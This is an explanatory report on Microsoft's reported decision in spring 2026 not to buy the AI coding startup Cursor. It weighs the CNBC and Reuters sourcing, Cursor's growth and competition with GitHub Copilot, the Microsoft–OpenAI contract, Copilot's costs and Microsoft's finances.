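# Microsoft's decision not to buy Cursor in 2026

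## What were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and how did they compete?

Cursor is an AI code editor and coding agent. Developers use it to write programs with the help of a language model, or to hand whole programming tasks over to one. It is made by Anysphere, Inc., a San Francisco startup usually called Cursor after its product. Microsoft considered buying the company in spring 2026 but decided against it. Reuters reported in May that people inside Microsoft feared regulators would not allow the deal, because Microsoft already owned a competing product, GitHub Copilot. By then SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had secured a right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, as Nusca reported in *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor* (2026). SpaceX completed the purchase in August after finishing the regulatory procedures, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60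 Billion Acquisition of AI Platform* (2026).

People inside Microsoft feared merger review. Competition authorities examine large purchases, usually before they are completed, to judge whether they would harm competition, and can demand changes or try to block them. A buyer that already sells a rival product faces closer scrutiny. How much scrutiny Microsoft would have faced depends on how directly Copilot and Cursor competed, which changed considerably between 2021 and 2026.

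### From finishing lines to finishing tasks

Programmers mostly work in an integrated development environment, or IDE, a program that puts the text editor, file list, debugger and command line in one window. The first AI coding assistants ran inside the IDE and only used a language model to suggest how to continue the line a developer was typing, which the developer could accept or ignore. GitHub Copilot pioneered this kind of autocomplete in 2021, according to Asplund in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, an analysis from the research firm Sacra. GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018, is a service where developers store and collaborate on code.

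Cursor began with the same idea and extended it. Pressing the Tab key completes the current line, and pressing it again makes the next edit the model expects, which may be further down the file or in another file. Developers can also type a question or request into a chat panel and point the model to particular files, according to Sacra's company profile *Cursor*. They then review the proposed changes on screen. A person stays at the keyboard throughout and approves each step.

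A developer gives a coding agent a goal, and the agent carries out the steps to reach it. An agent told to fix a bug can search the code, edit several files, run the tests, read the error messages and try again before the developer reviews the result. *Cursor's crossroads*, a Fortune profile (Garfinkle, 2026), described Cursor as helping people write code faster and Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, as writing the code for them. That was a fair account of the two products' reputations but a less accurate one of what Cursor could do, because Cursor had offered agents since 2024. Its president, Oskar Schulz, told Garfinkle that 95% of its users were agent users.

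In *Meet the new Cursor*, company founders Truell and Asif wrote that they had made the same change in their own work within a year, going from editing files by hand to working with agents that wrote most of their code. They were announcing Cursor 3. The Decoder noted that the team rebuilt its interface from scratch around agents and kept the traditional editor layout as an option.

### An editor built on Microsoft's code

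Four MIT classmates, Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger, founded Anysphere in early 2022. They first built AI models to help mechanical engineers design parts. None of them had expertise in that field, and they turned to a code editor instead, according to Forbes' *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026). They released the editor, Cursor, in March 2023.

Microsoft publishes the source code of its editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), for anyone to reuse, and Anysphere built Cursor as a fork, or separate version, of that code. It could instead have written an extension, an add-on that runs inside VS Code, as Copilot does. But Truell told Garfinkle that the company wanted its own development environment and needed to be able to edit anything on the screen.

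According to the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, Microsoft's rules prevent VS Code extensions from redesigning the built-in chat panel, drawing over built-in views such as the file explorer, or reliably reading everything that appears in the terminal. Copilot faced fewer of these limits because Microsoft gave it access to internal and provisional interfaces. Developers can check the foundation's list of technical limits, but its warnings about the long-term drawbacks of forks deserve some skepticism because it promotes its own base for building editors, Eclipse Theia, as the better choice.

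Forking VS Code gave Anysphere a familiar product quickly, but it also created recurring work. Microsoft releases a new version of VS Code every month, and Anysphere must merge the changes or fall behind. When forum user RyotaMurakami asked about this in *Are there any plans to upgrade Cursor's VSCode version in the future?*, Cursor replied that it periodically updates to newer VS Code versions and that some Microsoft-specific features are not available to it. Security fixes can arrive late for the same reason. Another forum user, vndre, complained in *Fix your know 94 vulnerabilities you selfish devs* of 94 known flaws that Cursor had inherited from outdated components.

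Cursor's dependence on extensions, which add support for programming languages or connect the editor to other tools, was more serious. VS Code is open source, but Microsoft's extension store and several of Microsoft's own extensions are not. The licence for its C# tools, for example, also requires users to follow the store's terms. In April 2025, Microsoft's C and C++ extension suddenly stopped working in Cursor and the other VS Code forks, and developers lost debugging and code hints. The Eclipse Foundation traced this to a licence clause, in place since 2020, that restricts the extension to Microsoft's own products.

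Cursor users complained about the block in the forum thread *C/C++ Extension Usage Restriction Message Appears in Cursor*. One called it a tactic to make Copilot more competitive, and another linked it to the recent arrival of agents in VS Code, though these comments don't prove Microsoft's motives. The thread also includes a workaround, which was to install an older version of the extension. For most other extensions, the forks rely on Open VSX, an alternative registry that lacks many of those in Microsoft's store. This creates a security risk. The security firm Koi found that Cursor and similar editors were recommending extensions that did not exist in Open VSX, so an attacker could have claimed the missing names, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*.

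Microsoft could make Cursor worse for some users, but it could not take back code it had already published. The April 2025 block had no obvious effect on Cursor's sales, which reportedly more than doubled that spring. Cursor's agents have since become available outside its own editor, including on the web, on phones, in the messaging service Slack and in JetBrains' editors.

### How fast Cursor grew

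Cursor's valuation rose nearly twelvefold between January and November 2025. Sacra lists a $60 million round at a $400 million valuation in August 2024 and a $105 million round at $2.5 billion that December. Garfinkle also gives $2.5 billion as the valuation at the start of 2025. In June 2025 Cursor raised $900 million at $9.9 billion, according to Reuters. On 13 November it announced a further $2.3 billion at $29.3 billion, with Google and Nvidia among the investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Google back $2.3B round for AI code editor startup Cursor* (2025).

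Truell was not looking for an exit, at least in public. In December 2025 he said the company was concentrating on new features rather than a stock market listing (Nolan, 2025). The following March he told Garfinkle that he wanted to build an independent company that would last.

Outsiders followed Cursor's sales through its annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Au Yeung (2025), in the Wall Street Journal, described the measure as an extrapolation of the next twelve months from recent sales. A company with annualised revenue of $2 billion took in about $167 million that month, and if it is growing fast, it sold far less than $2 billion over the past year.

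The published figures cover different dates and come from different kinds of sources. Some are Cursor's own, some come from unnamed people who talked to reporters at outlets such as Forbes and the technology news site The Information, and some are Sacra's estimates. Silicon Canals, which has traced the figures over time, makes much the same distinctions.

| Month | Annualised revenue | Origin of the figure |
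|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $100 million | Sacra, cited by Silicon Canals |
| May 2025 | $500 million | Press report (Garfinkle) |
| November 2025 | Over $1 billion | Cursor's statement to Reuters |
| End of 2025 | $1.2 billion | Estimate by Sacra |
| February 2026 | Over $2 billion | Unnamed investors and insiders (Garfinkle, Forbes) |
| March 2026 | $2.7 billion | Press report (The Information) |
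| May 2026 | $4 billion | Estimate by Sacra |

Reports that put Cursor's annualised revenue at $2 billion and at $4 billion in spring 2026 are compatible because they describe different months. Revenue grew by about 28% a month from November to March. Sacra's figure of $4 billion for May is only an estimate, but reaching it from $2.7 billion in March would take growth of about 22% a month, so it doesn't imply a sudden jump. The $2 billion figure, for February, was first published by Bloomberg and came from an insider with a reason to share it. Techzine's *Annual revenue of AI coding assistant Cursor reaches $2 billion* remarked that the timing did not look coincidental, since talk of a slowdown at Cursor had spread on social media the week before. The Information's later number makes the February figure more credible.

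Estimates of what Cursor was worth depend heavily on which month's figure is used. SpaceX's price of $60 billion is 30 times the February figure, the multiple given in an analyst note by PitchBook (2026), and 15 times the May figure, which Asplund uses. A bidder studying the company in early spring would have seen a multiple closer to 30.

Cursor's customers changed as it grew. It offered a free tier, a $20 monthly plan for individuals, a business plan at $40 per user and, from June 2025, a $200 plan for heavy users. By December 2025 more than a million people used it daily, according to Contrary Research. Large negotiated contracts still made up only 13.6% of annualised revenue in November 2025, according to documents seen by Forbes. Businesses of all sizes accounted for about 60% of revenue by March 2026, but that figure also includes small teams on standard plans, so the two percentages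 are not comparable.

### Copilot's early lead and what became of it

According to Asplund, Copilot had annualised revenue of $400 million in November 2024 and Cursor had $65 million. Copilot had started earlier and had GitHub's backing. A company that already kept its code on GitHub could get code storage, automated testing, issue tracking and the AI assistant from one supplier that its security department had vetted. Sacra notes that many companies blocked new tools such as Cursor and used GitHub's instead. Cursor responded by adding audit logs and other controls for large customers. In December 2025 it also agreed to buy Graphite, a code review service, which brought it into closer competition with GitHub.

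Copilot kept growing throughout. In January 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it had 4.7 million paid subscribers, 75% more than a year before, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Copilot usage is rising* (2026). Microsoft had earlier counted 20 million users, including those who didn't pay. By April nearly 140,000 organisations used Copilot and the number of enterprise subscribers had almost tripled, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q3 Earnings*. *Microsoft Is All-In on Agentic AI and Vibe Coding* reports that Copilot would switch to usage-based pricing from 1 June 2026, so a customer's bill would depend on how much work the AI did. This pricing suits agents, which can run for a long time on a single request.

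Copilot's user numbers did not fall, but Cursor probably overtook it in revenue during 2025. If Copilot's revenue grew at the same rate as its paid subscribers, it rose from $400 million in late 2024 to roughly $700 million by January 2026. Sacra's figure for Cursor was $1.2 billion at the end of 2025. The Copilot estimate is rough because subscribers may have moved to more expensive or cheaper plans, but it would have to be far too low for Copilot to have stayed ahead. Cursor increased its revenue by winning over individual developers, many of whom preferred its editor and found that it handled large projects well.

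Both products gained a different kind of competitor in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview. Developers type instructions at a command line, and one or more agents do the work. Adoption was slow at first, but it sped up thanks to stronger models in May 2025 and another, Opus 4.5, that November. By February 2026 Claude Code's annualised revenue had reached $2.5 billion, more than Cursor's. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, relaunched its own coding agent, Codex, in April 2025, and Asplund puts Codex's annualised revenue at $1 billion in January 2026.

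Forbes reports that Cursor employees returned from the holidays on 5 January 2026 to a company meeting with a slide deck titled "War Time". Some of them had used Opus 4.5 over the break and found that developers no longer needed to check every line it wrote, which cast doubt on the need for an editor designed for people and AI to refine code together. In February, more than 90 employees of Valon, a mortgage servicing startup, cancelled their Cursor subscriptions and moved to Claude Code. Posts declaring Cursor dead spread on social media.

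The revenue figures do not support the posts, since Cursor's sales doubled in the same three months. There were milder signs of strain, though. Ramp, which issues corporate credit cards, saw Cursor's revenue rise through February while the share of AI-buying businesses using it fell slightly. Garfinkle talked to six developers and founders, all of whom combined several tools, including Cursor and Claude Code. The sample is small, but this habit would explain how all these products could grow at once, since a customer gained by one was not always lost by another.

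### Buying from its rivals

Cursor depended on its new competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, for most of the models that wrote code in its editor. OpenAI's Startup Fund had also been an early investor in Cursor. In early 2025, when Cursor was Anthropic's largest customer, Anthropic called to show it a preview of Claude Code, which at first glance did not look like a competitor to an editor. During that year Anthropic also gave Cursor early access to its models and used Cursor's feedback to improve them.

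The arrangement put Cursor at a disadvantage on price, because it paid roughly retail prices for models that Anthropic could use at cost. According to a person familiar with Cursor's internal analysis, the company estimated in 2025 that a $200 monthly subscription to Claude Code could consume up to $2,000 worth of computing. A different source later told Forbes that the figure had risen to about $5,000. Both figures come from people who had seen analyses of a competitor's costs, not from Anthropic. They refer to what the heaviest users could consume, not the average.

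The pressure still showed in Cursor's finances. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, its gross margin was negative 23%, The Information reported, meaning it spent about $1.23 on delivering its service for every dollar customers paid. The real margin may have been even lower. The Information names Cursor as an example of startups that book part of the cost of running AI models as marketing, which improves the gross margin but leaves the total loss unchanged. By April the margin was slightly above zero. Sacra credits the use of cheaper models, including Cursor's own, but adds that individual subscribers still cost the company more than they paid.

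Cursor has been training its own models, called Composer, since 2025. About 20 researchers took open models from Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, and trained them further on data that Cursor collects from its users' work. Part of this training was reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score. Cursor was betting that a smaller model built only for coding could compete with much larger general ones. At the January meeting, management made building the best coding model the company's first priority.

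By March 2026 Composer 1.5 was the second most popular model on Cursor's platform. Running it cost Cursor much less than buying from Anthropic, but customers paid $3.50 per million input tokens (the word fragments the model reads), twice the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex within Cursor. Its successor, Composer 2, lowered the standard price to $0.50. Garfinkle writes that Composer did better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on some benchmarks, while Composer 2 came in behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

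Even with Composer, Cursor still depended on its suppliers, most of which sold coding tools of their own. On 28 August 2026, by which time SpaceX owned Cursor, The Information reported that OpenAI had pulled its models from the product.

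## What was reported about Microsoft's interest, and how firm is it?

Almost everything the public knows about Microsoft's interest in Cursor comes from two news reports, published three weeks apart in spring 2026. Both relied on unnamed sources. Both said Microsoft considered buying Cursor and dropped the idea, but the antitrust explanation appears only in the later report.

### The April report

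The American business broadcaster CNBC published the story first, on 22 April, a day after SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy Cursor. According to *M&A has become unrecognizable*, a column for the news site Semafor (Hoffman, 2026), CNBC reporters Kate Rooney and Jordan Novet wrote that Microsoft had considered making an offer and decided not to. CNBC had two sources and withheld their names because the discussions were private.

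Both of CNBC's sources described Microsoft's interest, but only one said that the company had decided against a bid. Neowin's *Microsoft almost fought SpaceX for Cursor* and Aliyeva (2026), in *Microsoft reportedly eyed Cursor acquisition*, kept that distinction when they retold the story. Windows Central's *Microsoft explored buying Cursor before SpaceX lined up a $60 billion deal* (2026) gives the impression that both sources confirmed that Microsoft made no offer.

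CNBC apparently didn't explain why Microsoft decided not to buy Cursor. Neowin guessed that Microsoft might have expected criticism from regulators, or that SpaceX might have offered Cursor better terms, and it would not have needed to guess if CNBC had given a reason. Quartz's longer account gave no reason either. Windows Central called Cursor "more of a curiosity than a necessity" for a company that already had Copilot, but this was the writer's opinion.

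Hoffman's one-line summary is harder to interpret because it mentions Microsoft's decision in the same sentence as its efforts to strengthen Copilot. Those efforts could explain why Microsoft wanted Cursor, why it chose to do without it, or neither. The same column describes antitrust as "an afterthought" in current AI deals, which would be odd if fear of regulators had played a part in Microsoft's decision.

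### The May report

Reuters reported why Microsoft had not bought Cursor on 13 May, in *Exclusive-Microsoft eyeing startup deals for life after OpenAI* (2026). Deepa Seetharaman and Milana Vinn spoke to five people about Microsoft's search for AI startups, including its talks with a small company, Inception. Four of them said Microsoft had considered buying Cursor "this spring". Three said it dropped the idea because of "internal concerns" that a purchase "would not pass regulatory scrutiny", since Microsoft already owned GitHub Copilot.

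| Claim | People cited by CNBC | People cited by Reuters | Does the other outlet support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft considered buying Cursor | Two | Four | Yes |
| Microsoft dropped the idea | One | Three | Yes |
| Microsoft made no offer | One | None | Partly; Reuters writes that Microsoft "backed away" but does not mention an offer |
| Microsoft feared that regulators would not allow the deal because it owned Copilot | None | Three | No; CNBC apparently gave no reason |
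| SpaceX announced its deal shortly after Microsoft walked away | None | Number not given | Partly; CNBC placed Microsoft's interest before SpaceX's announcement, but did not date the withdrawal |

Microsoft's interest in Cursor and its decision not to buy the company are about as well supported as they can be by unnamed sources. CNBC and Reuters each reported both, and Reuters did not rely on CNBC's story. Their sources may overlap, however, so there may be fewer than six in total.

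Microsoft's reason for stopping is less certain, even though three people gave it. It comes from one newsroom, and the fourth person who told Reuters about the interest did not confirm it. Perhaps that person did not know why Microsoft stopped, or saw it differently. Reuters also did not say where its sources work. It called the concerns "internal", but people at a bank, an investor or Cursor itself could have heard about them second-hand.

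Motives are also harder to establish than events. Someone at a meeting may know that a colleague raised concerns about regulators but not whether those concerns decided the matter. A regulatory explanation also suits Microsoft, because it does not suggest that the company balked at the price or that Cursor was unwilling to sell. The three people may still be right. They were specific, agreed with one another, and named an obstacle that anyone comparing the two products would have noticed.

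### What the companies said

Neither Microsoft nor Cursor confirmed or denied the story when the reports came out. According to Windows Central, Microsoft did not comment to CNBC and Cursor did not respond. In May, Cursor and Inception declined to comment to Reuters, and SpaceX did not immediately respond. The Reuters report is mainly about Microsoft but includes no response from the company.

On 15 May, MT Newswires' *Microsoft Explores AI Startup Deals as It Broadens Strategy Beyond OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the Reuters report, added in an update that Microsoft had declined to comment. The summary also covered Inception and the wider search for startups, so the refusal was not specific to Cursor. Large companies routinely refuse to discuss acquisitions they may have considered, so this is hardly evidence either way.

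Truell, Cursor's chief executive, spoke publicly in April, but about SpaceX, the other buyer. Quartz quoted his post on X, in which he said he was "excited to partner with the SpaceX team to scale up Composer".

Michael Wetter, Microsoft's head of corporate development, was in court on the day the May report appeared. His department usually handles acquisitions, so he would probably know what happened. Reuters cites his testimony that Microsoft had spent more than $100 billion on its OpenAI investments and on building infrastructure and hosting, but cites nothing from him about Cursor.

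### When Microsoft looked and when it left

Reuters dates Microsoft's interest only to "this spring". It doesn't give the day Microsoft withdrew, but says SpaceX announced its deal "shortly after", so Microsoft must have withdrawn by 21 April. That leaves at most about seven weeks for Microsoft to take up the idea and drop it if spring began on 1 March, or about a month if it began at the equinox. Microsoft may have been watching Cursor for much longer before anyone seriously discussed a purchase.

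During the same period, on 19 April, CNBC reported that Cursor was in talks to raise $2 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). Quartz reported that Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and Thrive Capital planned to take part. SpaceX's AI business, xAI, had already begun renting computing capacity to Cursor the week before SpaceX's deal with Cursor became public, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*.

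That same Sunday, Cursor gave SpaceX an exclusive call option, which is a right, but not an obligation, to buy something at an agreed price within an agreed period. The date comes from the later merger agreement, quoted in Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?*, so it is better documented than anything about Microsoft's role. According to Quartz, the deal surprised even the investors who were about to put money into Cursor.

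SpaceX announced the option in a post on X on Tuesday 21 April. Some coverage is dated 22 April because of time zones. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026), for instance, is time-stamped 00:33 UTC on 22 April, when it was still Tuesday evening in New York. CNBC's story about Microsoft followed on Wednesday.

SpaceX signed its deal with Cursor two days before announcing it, and Reuters dates Microsoft's withdrawal only relative to the announcement. It is therefore unclear whether Microsoft withdrew before or after the signing. If it withdrew before 19 April, it could still have tried to buy Cursor. If it withdrew on 20 April, SpaceX already held exclusive rights, and Microsoft's worries about regulators no longer made much difference. The phrase "walked away" suggests the earlier date, but no report confirms it.

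### How the story grew in the retelling

Microsoft considered buying Cursor, but some later articles describe a contest that it lost. The Next Web's *Microsoft is quietly shopping for an OpenAI replacement*, which credits Reuters for its facts, calls Microsoft the "losing bidder" and says SpaceX bought its option "days later". CNBC's source said there was no offer, and "shortly after" could mean days or weeks. Neowin's headline refers to a "showdown" between Microsoft and SpaceX, but the article doesn't describe one.

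Quartz was more careful about the bid, but wrote that Microsoft's decision left "the door open" for SpaceX. This implies that Microsoft could have bought Cursor if it had wanted to. Nobody quoted in either original report said that.

The reason for the retreat changed too:

- Reuters reported a concern that the deal "would not pass" regulatory scrutiny.
- UC Today's *Microsoft Eyes AI Startup Deals as It Plans for Life After OpenAI* softened this to "might not pass".
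- MT Newswires wrote only of concerns about regulatory scrutiny.
- The Next Web described an "internal verdict" that this was a regulatory fight Microsoft did not want to pick.

Reuters' three sources support only the version in which Microsoft expected regulators to forbid the purchase. That expectation would have given it little reason to continue, however much it wanted Cursor. If Microsoft was only worried about a long review, it could have weighed the delay against what it would gain, and might have gone ahead at a lower price or for a more valuable startup.

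In *Life after OpenAI*, Fahrutdinov attributed the judgement to lawyers and wrote that Microsoft "pulled out of negotiations". Reuters mentions no lawyers and no negotiations with Cursor. The English text of his article is an AI translation checked by an editor, so the translation may have introduced some of these details. Either way, the article is not independent evidence that Microsoft took legal advice or negotiated with Cursor.

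### What the reports leave out

Neither Reuters nor the retellings of CNBC's story give a price Microsoft had in mind. Cursor's valuation does little to narrow down the price, because it was rising so quickly. Investors had valued the company at $29.3 billion in November, and by mid-April it was discussing a valuation of more than $50 billion. Windows Central wrote that Cursor had "received" the higher valuation, but the company was still in talks. Microsoft could have been considering a very different sum in early March than in the days before SpaceX signed.

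It is also unclear how far the idea got. "Weighed" and "considered" could describe a few slides in a strategy meeting or weeks spent going through Cursor's accounts. The reports do not give the length of the discussions, who led them, or whether Nadella or the board took part. The reasons for stopping the deal would be better evidence of Microsoft's policy if more senior people made the decision. If a small team dropped the idea early, its fear of regulators may have been little more than a first impression.

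The reports do not include Cursor's side. CNBC said the discussions were private, which could mean talks between the two companies or talks within Microsoft. Cursor had twice turned down approaches from OpenAI because its leaders wanted to stay independent, according to a Tipranks report cited by Quartz. If they would have refused Microsoft too, regulators were not the only obstacle to a deal, and perhaps not the first.

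The reports are just as vague about the legal concerns. None identifies the authority that people at Microsoft feared. It could have been one of the American agencies, the European Commission or the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), and a deal that one of them cleared might still fail with another. The reports also don't disclose whether Microsoft consulted outside competition lawyers. "Internal concerns" could refer to an executive's hunch or to a law firm's opinion based on sales data and customer interviews, which would deserve far more weight.

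Reuters mentions only "acquiring" Cursor, and the reports do not say whether Microsoft looked for a way around the problem, such as offering to sell part of its coding business or trying a hire-and-license deal. In such a deal, a company hires a startup's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the startup.

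## Apart from antitrust, what spoke for and against a deal?

Three of Reuters's sources said acquisitions could help Microsoft recruit AI talent and build a cutting-edge model by 2027, but they were describing its search for startups in general. Nobody has reported what Microsoft hoped to get from Cursor, or that the price, the overlap with Copilot or trouble with suppliers counted against the deal. Those arguments are inferences from contracts, accounts and product announcements, although many of the facts behind them are well documented.

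### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. By April 2026 it had paid $11.8 billion of a promised $13 billion, according to Reuters. The original deal guaranteed OpenAI a supply of computing power and gave Microsoft exclusive access to OpenAI's technology, which Microsoft used to build GitHub Copilot.

The contract also limited what Microsoft could build for itself. Two people told Reuters that it barred the company from making a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that can underlie many products) that could compete with OpenAI's. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, reported that Microsoft could not do its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks. The contract also capped how much computing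 power Microsoft could use to train a model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told them this was "a big limitation" for a company of its size. The ban on AGI work was to last until 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder.

Microsoft and OpenAI have revised their contract at least three times since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The two latest revisions matter most here, and Microsoft published their terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025) and *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (2026).

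| Period | Microsoft's own models | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models | Where OpenAI could offer its models to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 28 October 2025 | No AGI research, and a cap on model size | Exclusive | Azure, Microsoft's cloud service |
| 28 October 2025 to 26 April 2026 | Free to pursue AGI, alone or with partners | Exclusive until AGI; licence extended to 2032 | Azure |
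| From 27 April 2026 | Free to pursue AGI | Non-exclusive, to 2032 | Any cloud, with new products normally on Azure first |

The October agreement still limited the computing power Microsoft could use to develop AGI with OpenAI's technology, but the limit was far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time. Microsoft also kept a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI. In April it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a total cap.

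The October agreement let Microsoft train large models of its own, which made a startup with a model-training team more useful to it. This explains Microsoft's interest in Cursor better than the April amendment, which The Next Web calls the trigger for Microsoft's search for startups. The amendment cannot have triggered the interest in Cursor, because Microsoft had dropped the idea by 21 April, six days before the companies announced the amendment. Microsoft probably did know during the spring that its exclusive rights might end, since contracts of this size take time to negotiate.

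Cursor did not have much of a model to offer before then anyway. In its April 2026 announcement of the SpaceX partnership, Cursor wrote that it had released the first Composer less than six months earlier. By the time Cursor had shown it could train such models, Microsoft was free to make use of the people who trained them, but it had missed the lower prices of early 2025.

### What Cursor could have added

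Cursor could not have replaced OpenAI. Its researchers had built Composer, a specialised coding model, on other companies' open models. According to kwokchain's blog post *Cursor and SpaceX* (2026), they were only beginning to pre-train models from scratch, which is the first and usually most expensive stage of training. Microsoft would have gained Composer and the team behind it, but not a general model to run all its products on.

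The product was a stronger reason to buy. In October 2024 Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Copilot, the same model that had helped make Cursor popular. Some programmers said weeks later that they still preferred Cursor, according to CNBC's *OpenAI looked at buying Cursor creator before turning to AI coding rival* (2025). If both products offered the same model, Cursor's appeal must have come partly from how its engineers had built the editor around the model. Microsoft could not get that work from a model supplier.

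Quartz, citing CNBC, wrote that by April 2026 Cursor dominated the market and that Anthropic and OpenAI were also ahead of Microsoft. A purchase would have given Microsoft more than a million daily users, many of whom had chosen Cursor over Copilot or used both. It would also have brought in engineers when hiring was very expensive. Reuters reported that AI researchers could easily command tens of millions of dollars or more. According to The Next Web, SpaceX had hired two Cursor engineers, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, before its deal with the company.

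Cursor's records of coding work might have been valuable too. When a developer asks for a change, rejects the first attempt and accepts the second, the exchange shows which answer worked. Code is also unusually easy to check, because a program can run the tests. In its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing, SpaceX included prompts, rounds of revision and software design decisions in the "valuable developer interaction data" it expected to use. SpaceX was selling shares and had reason to praise a startup it might buy, but its description of the data is plausible.

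Nobody has reported that Microsoft wanted Cursor's records, and it had a large supply of its own. GitHub announced in March that from 24 April it would train AI models on data from individual Copilot users who did not opt out, according to TokenFeed (2026). Cursor's records would still have added some information, especially about how developers work with agents in a different editor. They were probably worth more to SpaceX, which had no coding product of comparable size.

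### Copilot's costs in April 2026

Microsoft was struggling to pay for the coding product it already had, GitHub Copilot. *Microsoft To Shift GitHub Copilot Users To Token-Based Billing, Tighten Rate Limits* describes internal documents obtained by Edward Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the AI industry. The documents covered plans to suspend new individual sign-ups, tighten usage limits and charge customers for the tokens they used. Zitron also reported that the cost of running Copilot had nearly doubled since January. His summary refers to the weekly cost, which makes more sense than the "week-over-week cost" in the article, a phrase that would normally mean the change from one week to the next.

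GitHub confirmed the pause on 20 April in *Changes to GitHub Copilot plans for individuals* (2026). It stopped accepting new customers for its Student, Pro and Pro+ plans, though the free plan stayed open and existing customers could still upgrade. It also tightened usage limits and removed Anthropic's Opus models, among the most expensive it offered, from the $10 Pro plan. The following week it disclosed that it had also paused website purchases of Business plans. GitHub began gradually reopening individual sign-ups on 17 June, according to its *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026).

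None of these announcements mentions the reported doubling, but they do support the general picture of rising costs. GitHub wrote in *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans* that it had become common for "a handful of requests to incur costs that exceed the plan price". It wrote in *GitHub Copilot is moving to usage-based billing* (2026) that it had absorbed much of the rising cost and could not sustain the old pricing. GitHub also later announced most of the measures in Zitron's documents, so the documents were probably genuine. This makes the cost figure credible, but its only source is still one writer's account of a leak.

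The problem was that Copilot charged for agents by the request. A customer on the $39 Pro+ plan could make 1,500 requests a month, and GitHub temporarily counted each request to Opus 4.7 as 7.5 of them. That allowed 200 Opus requests at about 20 cents each. At Anthropic's list price of $25 per million output tokens, 20 cents buys about 8,000 tokens of output, not counting what the model has to read. An agent that works on a large project for an hour can easily use far more. Microsoft may have paid less than list price, and most customers did not use their full allowance on Opus, but heavy users could clearly cost Microsoft more than they paid.

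These costs could have been a reason to buy Cursor. On its April earnings call, Microsoft forecast a lower gross margin for its whole cloud business, partly because of rising Copilot usage, according to a summary by Dolphin Research. The standard input price of Cursor's Composer 2 was a tenth of the list price of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, so Microsoft could have paid Anthropic less if Copilot's users had accepted Composer for routine work. But Cursor was also losing money on individual subscribers, so a purchase would have given Microsoft a second service with the same problem.

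No report connects Copilot's costs with the decision about Cursor. GitHub announced the pause only a day before SpaceX announced its option, but the costs had been growing since January. Managers weighing a purchase in March or April would probably have known about them.

### Could Microsoft afford it?

By mid-April, Microsoft would probably have had to pay more than $50 billion for Cursor. On 17 April, Bloomberg's *Cursor In Talks to Raise $2 Billion at Over $50 Billion Value* (2026) reported that investors were discussing a valuation above that figure before the new money, which would have made Cursor worth more than $52 billion after the round. A buyer of a whole company usually has to pay a higher price per share than investors buying a small stake, and SpaceX agreed on $60 billion. Microsoft's price is an inference, because its own figure has never become public.

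The figures in this table come from Microsoft's earnings release for the quarter ending 31 March 2026, except for the spending plan, which comes from SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft beats expectations but its guidance comes up light, disappointing investors* (2026).

| Microsoft's finances | Amount | A $50 billion price would equal |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments, 31 March 2026 | $78.3 billion | 64% of it |
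| Cash from operations, January to March | $46.7 billion | 107% of it |
| Spending on property and equipment, January to March | $30.9 billion | 162% of it |
| Planned capital spending in 2026 | About $190 billion | 26% of it |
| Spending on acquisitions and intangible assets, July to March | $1.3 billion | 39 times as much |

Microsoft could have afforded Cursor. Its profit for the quarter was $31.8 billion, so a price of $50 billion was less than five months' earnings. Its long-term debt was only about equal to one quarter's profit, and it could have borrowed or paid in shares.

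Microsoft had other uses for the money, though. After spending on property and equipment, dividends and share buybacks, it had about $4 billion left from the quarter's operating cash, so to buy Cursor it would have had to draw on its savings, borrow or issue shares. Its cash and short-term investments had already fallen by $16 billion since June 2025, and investors were watching its cash closely. According to investingLive (2026), Microsoft's market value fell by $357 billion in a single day after the previous quarter's results, but lower capital spending than expected eased investors' concerns in April.

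Managers could also weigh buying Cursor against building more data centres. Microsoft's customers wanted more computing power than it could supply, so each new data centre had buyers waiting. The return on Cursor was much harder to predict. Developers could change tools easily, as Valon's employees had shown in February, and Cursor had few assets apart from its cash, software and staff. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor had $3.1 billion in total assets at the end of its financial year, including $2.7 billion in cash. Nearly all of a $50 billion price would therefore have been for growth that Cursor had yet to achieve.

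### Two similar products and shared suppliers

A deal would have left Microsoft with two AI coding assistants in closely related editors. It could have kept both and paid for much of the same work twice, or merged them and risked driving away people who had picked Cursor because it wasn't Copilot. Windows Central's opinion was that Microsoft's leaders probably preferred to improve what they had built. That is sensible reasoning, since Copilot already had millions of paid subscribers and Microsoft could try to copy Cursor's best features for far less than $50 billion.

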